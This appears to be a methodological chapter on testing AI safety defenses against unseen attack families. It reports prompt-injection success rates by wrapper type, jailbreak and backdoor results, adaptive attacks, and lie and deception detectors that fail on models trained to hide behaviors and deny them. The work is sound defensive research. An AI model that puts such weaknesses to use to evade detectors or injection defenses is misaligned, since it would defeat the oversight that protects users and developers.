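A designer can get a rough idea of which attacks belong together by trying them on several undefended models. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide suitable data in *ToolHazard*. They built simulated workplaces in which an AI agent uses tools to complete long tasks, and planted an attacker's instruction in material the agent would read. They presented the instruction in six ways, called wrappers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on four of their seven models. These models are all at least a generation old now, but the pattern across wrappers matters more here than the exact success rates.

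| Wrapper | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Important template | 51 | 71 | 23 | 73 |
| Multi-turn | 33 | 58 | 24 | 73 |
| Decision hijacking | 45 | 50 | 36 | 75 |
| Reasoning criteria | 45 | 30 | 63 | 40 |
| Tool selection | 59 | 76 | 33 | 73 |

Models that resist tool selection also tend to resist the important template. The two attacks' success rates have a correlation of 0.90 across the seven models, so the attacks may exploit the same weakness. Reasoning criteria has almost no correlation with either. It was the most successful wrapper against Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only basic combined did worse against GPT-4.1.

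If the development set already contained tool selection, reasoning criteria would probably make a farther holdout than the important template. The evidence for this is weak, because with only seven models the interval for the 0.90 is about 0.44 to 0.98, and categories that expose the same weakness may still need different remedies. But a designer can make the comparison before the search begins, without training anything.

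Basic combined attacks would make a useless test for a defense of GPT-5, which already resists 99% of them.

Attack tests that lie close to the development set can still be hard. Mou and colleagues kept the tool-selection wrapper the same and moved the planted text. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent met the text early in its task and when the text came near the end of a tool's output. A designer who tests a defense with the text in only one position may overestimate how well it handles the same attack in another.

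### Results on unseen attacks

Mou and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models on attacks in 60 simulated workplaces and tested them in 28 others. Attack success fell from 36% to 18% for the larger model, but only from 25% to 23% for the smaller. Training and testing used the same six wrappers, so the experiment tested new workplaces but not new attack families.

Mou and colleagues then tested on AgentDojo, an independent benchmark for the same kind of attack, where the attack success rate fell from 29% to 18% and from 14% to 7%. AgentDojo's tools and tasks are far from the training data, but its attacks may be quite close to it, because the paper describes them as the basic combined wrapper kind, which was in the training set.

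They report that the models remained robust in a separate test with attack strategies absent from training. The strength of this evidence depends on how different those strategies were from the six used in training. A strategy that works like the important template would be a much easier test than one as distinct as reasoning criteria.

#### Jailbreaks and prompt injection in the ten-failure study

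Chen and colleagues report that, on the development benchmarks, the winning methods closed 67% of the headroom for jailbreaks and 79% for prompt injection. The top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for both failures, which used an unseen jailbreak family and a tool-using agent. It did the same for the other eight failures.

Beating the untrained model on one hidden benchmark is weak evidence that training helped, since a gain of any size counts, but beating it on all ten is stronger evidence. If training had no real effect on these benchmarks, and each result were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of ten gains would be about 1 in 1,000. So some of the benefit of training carried over, though the number of gains doesn't measure how much.

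The Petri audits add attacks that no benchmark contains. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues told the auditing model to invent its own way of disguising a harmful request, then had a judge score how much the target helped, from 1 for a clear refusal to 10. For prompt injection, scored on a similar scale, the average in three-turn audits fell from 8.7 for the untrained model to 2.1 for the winning method. Not all of these attacks belong to new families. For the jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues suggested role-play, hypothetical questions, appeals to authority and obscured text, and role-play was already in the development set. Sorting the conversations by technique would show whether the defense did as well against the unfamiliar techniques.

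Transfer was much worse when the agents had a single development benchmark:

| Developed on | Headroom closed on that benchmark | Result on unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 71% | −12% and 2% of headroom closed |
| HarmBench (jailbreaks) | 69% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench (jailbreaks) | 24% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |
| StrongREJECT (jailbreaks) | 79% | Average change within 0.03 of zero |

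The jailbreak figures in the middle column are for the median agent's best method, while the last column uses each team's winner. The three jailbreak teams trained and scored 453 methods between them, so the lack of transfer wasn't due to a short search. Evidently, a method can score high on one attack benchmark without any general improvement.

The same experiment shows that a test made up only of attacks can give high scores to models that refuse too much. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80% of the headroom and the accepted ones 29%. Some rejected models answered as few as 6% of harmless requests, and a model like that would do very well against an unseen attack family. Every held-out attack set therefore needs harmless requests beside it, preferably ones that resemble the attacks, such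 as innocent role-play.

#### SafeEvolve's three families

Training against known attacks can also make a model more vulnerable to others. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined an automated search with reinforcement learning. The search edits the agent's written guidance, a safety prompt and a bank of short procedures, and keeps an edit if the agent then does better on the same tasks. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to use this guidance, rewarding safe and useful behavior. The development tasks included harmful user requests and instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

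They tested the result on three kinds of attack from Agent Security Bench, a benchmark they had not used in development. Direct prompt injection puts the attacker's instruction in the user's prompt, and indirect injection puts it in outside material. The third plants a hidden trigger in the example plans the agent works from. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Untrained agent | Reinforcement learning alone | SafeEvolve |
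|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 89.3 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 10.5 | 25.8 | 0.5 |
| Backdoor in the agent's plans | 20.0 | 91.0 | 2.5 |

Indirect injection was one of the attack types used in development, although Mao and colleagues describe all three families as held out. That row therefore tests a familiar technique on a new benchmark. The other two rows are better tests of unseen attacks. SafeEvolve stopped nearly all the backdoor attacks, but most direct injections still worked.

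The middle column is more alarming because reinforcement learning with the same reward but without the evolved guidance raised the success rate of backdoor attacks from 20% to 91%. A designer who tested only on AgentDojo would have had no warning of this, since the same training slightly reduced attack success there, from 2.4% to 1.8% for one model and from 13.4% to 9.8% for another.

SafeEvolve's refusal rate on backdoor attacks rose from 5% to 27.5%, which could account for the whole fall in attack success. On indirect injection, it refused slightly less than the untrained agent, so the improvement there must have come from ignoring the planted instruction. Mao and colleagues report attack success and refusal rates for this test but not the share of legitimate tasks completed, which would show whether the extra refusals made the agent less useful.

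### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Whoever wrote a new family of attacks did so without knowing about the defense being tested. Once that defense is in use, attackers can study its refusals, change their approach and try again. A fixed attack is therefore likely to be weaker than the ones the defense will meet, however far it lies from the development set.

Research on image classifiers gives good reason to take this objection seriously. In the 2020 paper *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defenses by designing attacks around how each one worked. The papers that proposed those defenses had tried to include adaptive attacks, but had not adapted them well enough. Mao and colleagues warn that using a fixed set of attacks during development also limits what an evolving agent can learn to resist, and suggest developing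 attackers and defenses together.

Retrying is the mildest form of adaptation. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may never get through. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than one who repeats the same attack.

Defenders can also adapt, but this carries risks. Mao and colleagues tried updating the agent's bank of procedures during reinforcement learning instead of fixing it beforehand. On a benchmark of harmful requests, one model's harm score was 27.0 with a continually updated bank and 12.3 with a fixed one. An updated defense needs a new held-out test, because the earlier result came from a version no longer in use.

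Results on a fixed unseen family are still useful for several purposes:

- **Showing a weakness.** If an attack written without knowledge of the defense succeeds, a real attacker can simply copy it. A poor score needs no allowance for adaptation.
- **Showing that a method learned more than its development attacks.** A method that only recognizes familiar wording should gain little on a new technique, provided that it hasn't merely started to refuse everything.
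- **Comparing methods.** Every defense faces the same attacks, so the comparison is easy to repeat. The order could still change under adaptive attack, especially if one defense relies on attackers not knowing how it works.
- **Estimating protection against unskilled attackers.** Many people will copy a published attack without changing it, and for them a fixed test is fairly realistic.

A good result supports a narrow claim, such as that the defense refused 90% of attacks from two techniques that were absent from development, neither of which was designed to defeat it. It doesn't support the broader claim that the defense is "robust to unseen attacks".

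To claim more, the designer has to let someone attack the finished defense. The attacker could be a human team or an automated search that edits attacks and keeps the ones that succeed. The report should state what the attackers knew about the defense, how many attempts they had and how their success rate grew with the number of attempts. It should also include their results against an undefended model, because failure against both shows only that the attackers were weak.

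## Larger models and models from other families

A defense can stop unfamiliar attacks and still depend on the one model that the search used. Automated searches mostly run on small open models because each trial is cheap, while many of the people who want the result use much larger ones. Three different tests cover parts of that step:

| Test | What changes | Claim a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
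| A larger model of the same family | Size, and usually ability | The method works on bigger versions of this model |
| Another family at a similar size | Developer, architecture and training data | The method doesn't depend on one developer's choices |
| A production model | Usually all of these, plus the training code, the data and the safety training already in place | The method adds something to what a company already does |

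Parameter count is a poor way to compare the ability of models from different families. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a widely used index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, a newer reasoning model with a thirty-fifth of the parameters. A larger held-out model from another family can therefore be less capable than the development model.

### Moving a detector or rerunning its recipe

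A claim that a method "transfers" can also mean two different things. The designer may have applied a trained artifact, such as a detector, to the new model unchanged, or trained a new one on that model in the same way.

*ActMap* (2026) gives results for both. Its detector reads a model's internal activations while the model writes an answer, and estimates whether the answer is wrong. The results are in AUC, the same measure as the ROC-AUC of the earlier hallucination detectors, here on a scale where 0.5 means random guessing.

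| Detector | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, trained on one trivia dataset | Another question dataset, same models | 0.837 |
| Frozen, trained on two models | A third model, same datasets | 0.510 |
| Frozen, trained on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 0.520 |
| Retrained on Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 0.868 |

The frozen detector still worked on a new dataset but was useless on a larger model from the same family. When the detector was retrained with the same recipe, it worked at least as well on the larger model as on the smaller one. Someone who tested only the frozen detector would wrongly conclude that the approach fails at 32 billion parameters. However, retraining helps only users who can collect labeled answers from their own model.

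Frozen detectors of this kind fail because separately trained networks don't share internal coordinates. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares probes (simple classifiers that read activations) for harmful responses in Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. Every pair of probes had an absolute cosine similarity below 0.02. For comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with a few billion parameters, typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.016. The four models may well represent harm in similar ways, but the weights of a probe trained on one model don't pick out harm in another.

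Further training can weaken a probe even when the model's family and size stay the same. The same paper's probes had an AUC of 0.942 on the chat version of Mistral and 1.000 on the chat version of Llama. On the base versions, before safety training, the same probes scored 0.717 and 0.700. A company that continues training a model should therefore test its detectors again.

*TRACE* (2026) tests transferring only the labeled examples between models. It runs one model's labeled responses through a second model and trains a new detector on the second model's activations. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed within 0.055 of the score from training on the second model's own responses. In one such transfer, the score of another detector, Kelp, fell from 0.916 to 0.605. If a detector passes this test, users of a new model may not need to label its responses, though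 they still have to train a detector.

A training method such as the deception recipe changes the model's weights, and those changes can't be applied to a model with another architecture. Testing such a method on that model requires rerunning the recipe on it.

### Ten recipes on larger models

Chen and colleagues ran that test for each of their ten failures. They retrained a larger model with the method they had selected on the hidden benchmark, and scored it on the same benchmark. The larger model came from the same developer as the original model in six cases and from a different developer in four.

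| Failure | Developed on | Rerun on | Size ratio | Same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5× | Yes |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Phi-4 (14B) | 3.7× | Yes |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7× | Yes |
| Prompt injection, sycophancy, reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2× | Yes |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4 (14B) | 4.7× | No |
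| Concealing uncertainty, social bias | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4 (14B) | 2× | No |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8× | No |

For all ten failures, the method beat the untrained larger model on the hidden benchmark. In the Petri audits, the trained larger models were at least as safe as the untrained ones. The Petri result is cleaner evidence because the hidden benchmark had already been used for selection.

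The headline figure of 4.7 times the model size comes from the power-seeking test, which also changed the developer. The largest increase within one developer's models was 4.5 times, in the deception test. The four tests that changed developer are stronger evidence than "larger" implies, because the recipe still worked when both size and developer changed.

Several claims remain untested:

- No recipe went to another family at the same size, and no recipe went to both a relative and an outsider.
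- The six recipes that stayed with one developer, including the deception recipe, have no test on another family.
- The four that moved went to only two destinations, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B, which is little evidence about model families in general.
- No rerun used a model above 14 billion parameters.

Testing only on one developer's models can also hide settings that suit only those models. The winning deception recipe specifies a slower version of the attention code. A human researcher made the same choice in a proposal for the same failure, explaining that faster versions leave out a step Gemma 2 needs, which corrupts training. A rerun on Gemma-2-9B can't show whether the recipe's other settings also suit only Gemma. Three reruns of each recipe would separate the effects of model size and family: one on a larger model from the same family, one on a model of the original size from another family,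 and one on a larger model from another family.

#### New searches on large models

Chen and colleagues also ran new searches on larger models. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, trying to reduce ten failures at once. The average Petri harm score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the first model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the second. In another search, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

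These results support the claim that agents can search for methods on large models, but they don't show whether methods found on small models would have worked on large ones. This matters because each week-long search had 96 GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 75 hours of training in a typical small-model search. A team that has enough compute for the large search could include the best small-model methods as candidates and see where they rank.

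### When a model lacks an ability the method needs

In the weak-to-strong study, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the limited abilities of their small models and think that such methods might work on more capable ones. Capability matters for reinforcement learning because the method rewards a model's better attempts, so the model has to produce some good ones. With 16 attempts per question, only about 1.6% of questions will get at least one good attempt if 1 attempt in 1,000 is good, compared with about 81% if 1 in 10 is good.

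Conversely, a method that relies on a strong model's untrained judgments may fail on a small model whose judgments are poor.

Testing the winner on a larger model can't reveal good methods that the small-model search rejected. A designer can check for them by rerunning a few rejected methods alongside the winner, preferably ones that failed because the small model clearly lacked the ability to use them. If a rejected method beats the winner on the larger model, the small model was a poor place to search. A compute limit can also make a search miss good methods. Chen and colleagues' agents rarely tried reinforcement learning because each method had only one GPU for about 30 minutes.

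A larger model may also fail too rarely to leave much to fix. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models whether everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again in a new conversation where the user preferred the opposite answer. Gemma-2-2B reversed its answer 51.7% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 8.1%. A method that halved the reversals would lower the rate by about 26 percentage points on the smaller model and 4 on the larger.

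#### Scores that rise with size

A detector's score can rise with model size just because the mix of test cases changes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a lie detector on Llama 8B and 0.98 on Llama 70B. At both sizes, the detector caught nearly all the lies the model had been told to tell but barely detected spontaneous ones. Spontaneous lies made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive answers from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger. With those proportions, a detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.95 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. The apparent gain from size could therefore come almost entirely from the smaller share of spontaneous lies.

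Cooney and colleagues found a similar contrast over a much wider range of model sizes, with a new cause of lying reducing lie detectors' accuracy more than differences in size did. They tested four detectors on 31 open models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had been instructed or pressured to lie. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. They then trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden behaviors and deny them. On these models, the three detectors that use activations or word probabilities fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing.

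Some models may lack an ability that the test requires. A model lies only if it believes something other than what it says, and Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in most earlier models trained to deceive. Many of those were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which has a limited ability to report on itself. A detector may miss a "lie" from such a model because the model has only learned to repeat a false sentence.

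In Cooney and colleagues' own test models, the beliefs affect other tasks. One model trained to believe that the user is a woman uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, then denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions the belief, which confirms that the model has it but also favors the fourth detector, which reads that reasoning and scored 0.82.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

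Wen and colleagues applied EM Posterior, one of their agents' methods, to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using a different chat dataset and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat testbed. On Sonnet 4, their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic describes EM Posterior in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but a different method had reached 0.97 and was not part of the trial.

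EM Posterior relies on the untrained student's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had asked it only to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two full replies.

At least two explanations are consistent with the weak preferences and almost no gain. Sonnet may have had useful judgments that the A-or-B question didn't elicit, in which case the method was badly adapted. Or the production comparisons may have been so close that even Sonnet's best judgments would have added little, in which case the method doesn't transfer to this kind of data.

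There may also have been little room to improve. Wen and colleagues report the gain in points instead of PGR, and half a point would close half of a one-point gap but only a twentieth of a ten-point gap. The reported gain probably also overstates the true gain, because it is the best of several configurations.

Three checks would help separate these explanations, starting with the cheapest:

1. Ask the untrained model for its preferences in several ways and measure how often each agrees with the correct labels. This takes no training. If one way works much better, the first attempt was badly adapted.
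2. Train the model on correct labels to find the ceiling. If even that gains almost nothing, the trial couldn't have detected a good method.
3. Change the model and the data separately, by running the method on Sonnet with the original HelpSteer data and on the Qwen pair with the production data. If only the runs with production data fail, the data are the likelier cause.

The designer should also decide beforehand how much adaptation to allow. Otherwise, supporters of a method can blame every failure on too little effort. A failed trial still supports the narrow claim that a competent team with the production tools couldn't get the method working at its first attempt, which may be all a company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the method this month.

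### Detectors on unseen families

Evidence on whether frozen detectors transfer between model families is mixed, partly because the detectors measure different things. *Rift* (2026) reports the strongest transfer. It represents activations with a relative code instead of raw values, so the models' coordinates don't need to match. A deception probe trained on one of three families (Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2) and tested on another had an AUC between 0.87 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.933 over the six train-test pairs.

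Some of that success may come from probes recognizing the role-play prompts that told the models to lie. Most of the transfer remained when the prompt template changed, with 17 of 18 combinations still better than chance. But the Phi-3 result was still unresolved after a check for differences in answer length. The test also contains only instructed lies, which other detectors catch easily.

Jiang and colleagues gave their detectors only the text of the response, which avoided using internal coordinates. They collected 290,460 responses from 17 models in five families and kept the training and test topics separate. They also told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of a response, since that would have revealed the answer. Detection was still much worse on models that the detectors hadn't been trained on, which suggests that much of what they learn is specific to the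 training models.

Retraining for each family doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Their detector with the highest average score, retrained on each family's own responses, scored 88.1% on Mistral and 59.7% on Gemini. With only five families, the 95% interval around its 70.1% average is about ±13 points.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that detectors transfer better between related models than between distant ones. Transfer also depends on direction. A detector trained on weakly aligned models may learn openly harmful wording that is easy to recognize in other models' outputs, while one trained on carefully aligned models has less to learn from. A designer who tests transfer only from family A to family B therefore can't assume the same result from B to A.

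*CHORD* (2026), on hallucination detection, tests differences in model family and size separately. Its main test leaves out one family at a time, and a second test trains on models of one size group and tests on another. According to the paper, the second isn't a pure test of size, because open models from each family aren't available at every size.

### How independent model families are

Holding out a model family is a good test only if the family is really new to the method. Developers train on much of the same public text, and many also train on other models' outputs. For example, Meta trained Llama-3.2-3B partly on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, so the hallucination recipe in Chen and colleagues' study moved from the smaller model to one of its teachers. Models from different companies can be linked too. Microsoft has described its earlier Phi models as largely distilling the abilities of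 OpenAI's GPT-4.

Models from different developers share weaknesses. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Some kinds of attack worked across models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was not true. The results don't show whether shared training data caused the overlap, since any model built to follow instructions might have the same weakness.

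*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, raises a similar concern about AI research agents. Agents that share weights, training processes and data make correlated errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same reasoning applies to model families in a test. If the results from m families all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

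m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent families. With a correlation of 0.5, five families are worth 1.7 and twenty are worth 1.9. No number of them would be worth more than two.

As with attack families, the discount depends on the claim, and it applies only when the claim extends to models without the same ancestry.

Nobody has a good general estimate of ρ. A designer can roughly estimate it by comparing which questions the untrained models fail. If models from two families each fail 20% of the questions and their failures are unrelated, about 4% of the questions will be ones that both fail. If the overlap is 15%, the families probably have a lot in common, though some questions are hard for every model.

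A designer should leave related families out together. The five families in Jiang and colleagues' data include Gemini and Gemma, both made by Google, so a detector tested on Gemini after training on the other four would already have seen a related family. Leaving out both would be a stricter test, but it would also reduce the training data. Leaving out Gemini and Qwen instead, which removes about as many responses, would show how much of any drop comes from the smaller training set. If a detector will be trained only on open models and used on closed ones, the designer should leave out GPT and Gemini together to match that use.

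## Dividing a few families between development and testing

A designer who keeps related families together may have only a few independent ones, and must decide which the search can use. Adding an attack family to the development set may lead the search towards a more general method. But once the search has received scores on that family, the designer can no longer use it to test whether the method is general.

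*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) gives a small example of this trade-off. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, about half of them attacks, and trained a small text classifier to detect the attacks. On a random tenth of the training pool, the classifier made no mistakes. In a harder test, 60% of the attacks were of three types that Akhi had kept out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that would come from labeling every prompt an attack.

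Akhi then moved 24 of the encoded and split attacks into training. Accuracy on the remaining attacks, mixed with harmless prompts, rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither using four times as much of the original training data nor using a larger classifier had such an effect.

The 96.5% score covers familiar types of attack, so it doesn't show how the classifier would do on a type it still hasn't seen. Some of the gain also came from the classifier learning to treat encoded prompts as attacks, because every encoded prompt in its training data was one. When Akhi wrote harmless prompts in new encodings, the classifier correctly passed 92.0% of them before the 24 examples but only 9.3% afterwards. A designer who adds an attack family to the development set should therefore add harmless prompts in the same form.

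### Searches scored on a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite extreme in the single-benchmark runs described earlier. Their winners improved on the benchmark the search used but gained little or nothing on others.

The three jailbreak teams proposed 1,188 methods, and 405 of them passed the checks for lost capability and excessive refusal. For each team's winning method, the mean change on three unseen parts of the jailbreak suite was within 0.03 of zero.

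One of the three scores in that mean is the share of harmless prompts the model answers, as Chen and colleagues explain in the web version of the study. A method that refuses more of everything would lower this score and raise the two attack scores, so the mean could stay near zero even if fewer attacks succeeded. However, one score rose and two fell, so results on at least one unseen attack benchmark must have got worse. Some of those falls may be noise, but a generally effective defense should have improved both attack scores.

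The check for excessive refusal also mattered on StrongREJECT, where the methods that failed it closed 95.2% of the headroom and the methods that passed closed 43.1%.

In the main runs, which used three to five development benchmarks for each failure, the top methods for prompt injection and jailbreaks did improve performance on a hidden benchmark. Together with the results from the four single-benchmark teams, this is fairly good evidence for a broad development set. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the main jailbreak search had fewer agents. Chen and colleagues also didn't try intermediate numbers of benchmarks, so it's unclear whether a second benchmark would provide most of the benefit or each extra one would help.

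They advise developing on as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to foresee which single benchmark would lead to a general method. Someone who only wants the best method can follow that advice, but someone who also has to test that method needs to keep some benchmarks back.

### How a geometric mean rewards breadth

Several benchmarks don't force a search to find a general method if it can make up for failure on one with success on another. The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used in the main runs, makes this difficult. If a method closes fractions c₁ to cₙ of the headroom on n benchmarks, its score is

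score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

or zero if any fraction is zero or negative.

The winning method from the prompt-injection run that used a single benchmark closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. The ordinary average of these is 20.3%, the same as for a method that closes 20.3% on all three. The geometric mean gives the specialized method zero and the even one 20.3%.

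The geometric mean also affects which improvements are worth pursuing. Suppose a method closes 80%, 40% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks, for a score of 31.7%. Raising the 80% to 90% adds 1.3 points to the score, while raising the 10% to 20% adds 8.3. An ordinary average would rise by the same amount in both cases, so an agent might keep working on whichever benchmark was easiest.

Chen and colleagues ran four searches on sycophancy, each allowing different training methods. The weakest benchmarks kept the overall score low. The table gives the percentage of headroom that each search's winner closed on two of the three development benchmarks, and its overall score.

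| Training methods allowed | Feedback on users' work | ELEPHANT | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 41.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 37.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| The same, plus matching the output probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 61.9 | 12.9 | 18.7 |
| Any method | 67.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning on public data scored 41.0% on feedback, which would have added almost 14 points to an ordinary average. With the geometric mean, its overall score was only 6.0% because the method barely worked on ELEPHANT. Chen and colleagues did not test these winners on the hidden benchmark, so the experiment only measures breadth within the development set. They also did not run a search with several benchmarks and an ordinary average, so the effect of the formula cannot be separated from the effect of having more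 benchmarks.

The formula is sensitive to noise in the scores. If a model gets half of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is 7% of the headroom if the untrained model also scored 50%. Closing 2% of the headroom is then almost impossible to tell apart from closing 8%, but that difference on one benchmark multiplies the geometric mean of three benchmarks by 1.6. Luck on the hardest benchmark can therefore decide which method wins, so that benchmark should have the most questions.

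The formula also works badly when many benchmarks have little room to improve. When they searched on ten failures at once, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closes half the headroom on one failure and changes nothing else scores 5%, while one that closes a fifth on all ten scores 20%. This version ignores how much the other failures worsen, so Chen and colleagues separately rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse.

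### Development, selection and final test

Besides the development set, a designer may need a held-out selection set for choosing among finished methods and a held-out final test set whose scores nobody uses to choose or change anything. Chen and colleagues used each hidden benchmark for selection and kept the Petri audit for the final test.

Choosing among a few methods inflates the winner's score much less than choosing among 150. If three methods each have a true score of 70% on 200 questions, the best measured score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. With 150 such methods, it would be about 8.5 points too high. A selection set is still informative after it has been used to choose among a few methods, although its score for the chosen method is no longer unbiased.

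Chen and colleagues also got one unselected result from the same benchmark. They report that the method leading the development leaderboard, chosen before any hidden score affected the choice, beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Another designer can do the same by recording the development winner's score on the selection set before comparing the other candidates.

Whether a dataset serves for development or testing depends on how people use it. Petri was the final test for the small models, but in the week-long searches on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, the agents were improving the Petri score itself. The reductions in harm from those searches are therefore development results, and the designer would need another test to confirm them.

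### Why the selection rule belongs to the method

Two teams can run the same search and report different winners because they choose among the finished methods differently. Image-classification researchers met this problem in domain generalization, where a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and must do well on another, such as cartoons. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) complained that many papers didn't say how the researchers had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out that they had used the test data.

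They compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random settings and chose among them by three rules:

1. **Training-domain validation.** Choose the setting that does best on fresh samples from the training domains.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train a model without each training domain in turn, choose the setting with the best average on the missing domains, then retrain on all of them.
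3. **Oracle.** Choose the setting that does best on samples from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid benchmark, because a real user would not have those samples.

The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM), an algorithm meant to ignore cues that change between domains. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between color and label differs between domains. The figures are percentage accuracy on the unseen domain.

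| Selection rule | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, the two algorithms score about the same under the first rule, but IRM leads by almost 12 points under the oracle. A researcher who used the oracle for IRM and ordinary validation for the baseline would report an 18-point lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that every algorithm come with its own selection rule, and that researchers clearly label any result that used the test domain.

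Leave-one-domain-out scored 3.2 points lower than validating on fresh samples from the training domains, even though it seems the natural rule for finding a general method. Most of that gap comes from Colored MNIST, and excluding that dataset shrinks it to 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so after one is hidden for the test, each setting is scored using models trained on a single domain. This probably explains the poor choices. A designer with very few attack families could have the same problem.

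Later work has not settled on a rule. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) argues that the traditional rules may be unsuitable because reducing classification error can conflict with reducing differences between domains. It proposes a rule that considers both.

For an automated search, the method under test is the search plus the rule for picking its winner. Before the search starts, the designer should write down how many finished methods will be compared, on which data, and how many harmless requests a method may refuse. A designer who chooses the rule after seeing the final scores can pick one that favors a preferred method.

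### Eight attack families

Suppose a designer has working code for eight families of jailbreak: added suffixes, role-play, rewording, encoding, other languages, appeals to authority, split instructions and long conversations. The designer can use 1,000 prompts in the final test. The table compares leave-one-family-out with two ways of dividing the families. Leave-one-family-out repeats the search eight times and tests each winner on the family left out of its search.

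| | 5/1/2 split | 3/1/4 split | Leave-one-family-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development families | 5 | 3 | 6 in each search |
| Selection families | 1 | 1 | 1 in each search |
| Final test families | 2 | 4 | 1 in each search, 8 in all |
| Searches | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 95% interval for the mean refusal rate | ±137 points | ±24 points | ±13 points |
| Chance of including a family that beats the defense | 44% | 68% | 90% |

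The intervals use the between-family variance from the earlier jailbreak example. The last row assumes that a quarter of all unseen families would beat the defense and that the test families are a random draw.

With two test families, the result depends heavily on which two are chosen. Akhi's classifier caught 88% of split instructions and 18% of encoded attacks, having trained on neither. A designer who had tested it only on split instructions would have thought it worked quite well.

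The 3/1/4 split gives a better test, but the search may find a less general method because it has only three development families. Nobody has measured how much generality the fourth and fifth families add, but the ten-failure study shows that searches with as few as three development benchmarks can find methods that carry over to a new benchmark. The 3/1/4 split therefore seems the better choice for a claim about unseen attacks, provided the three development families use clearly different techniques. A company that cares more about the defense than about the claim might prefer 5/1/2 and plan to watch for new attacks after release.

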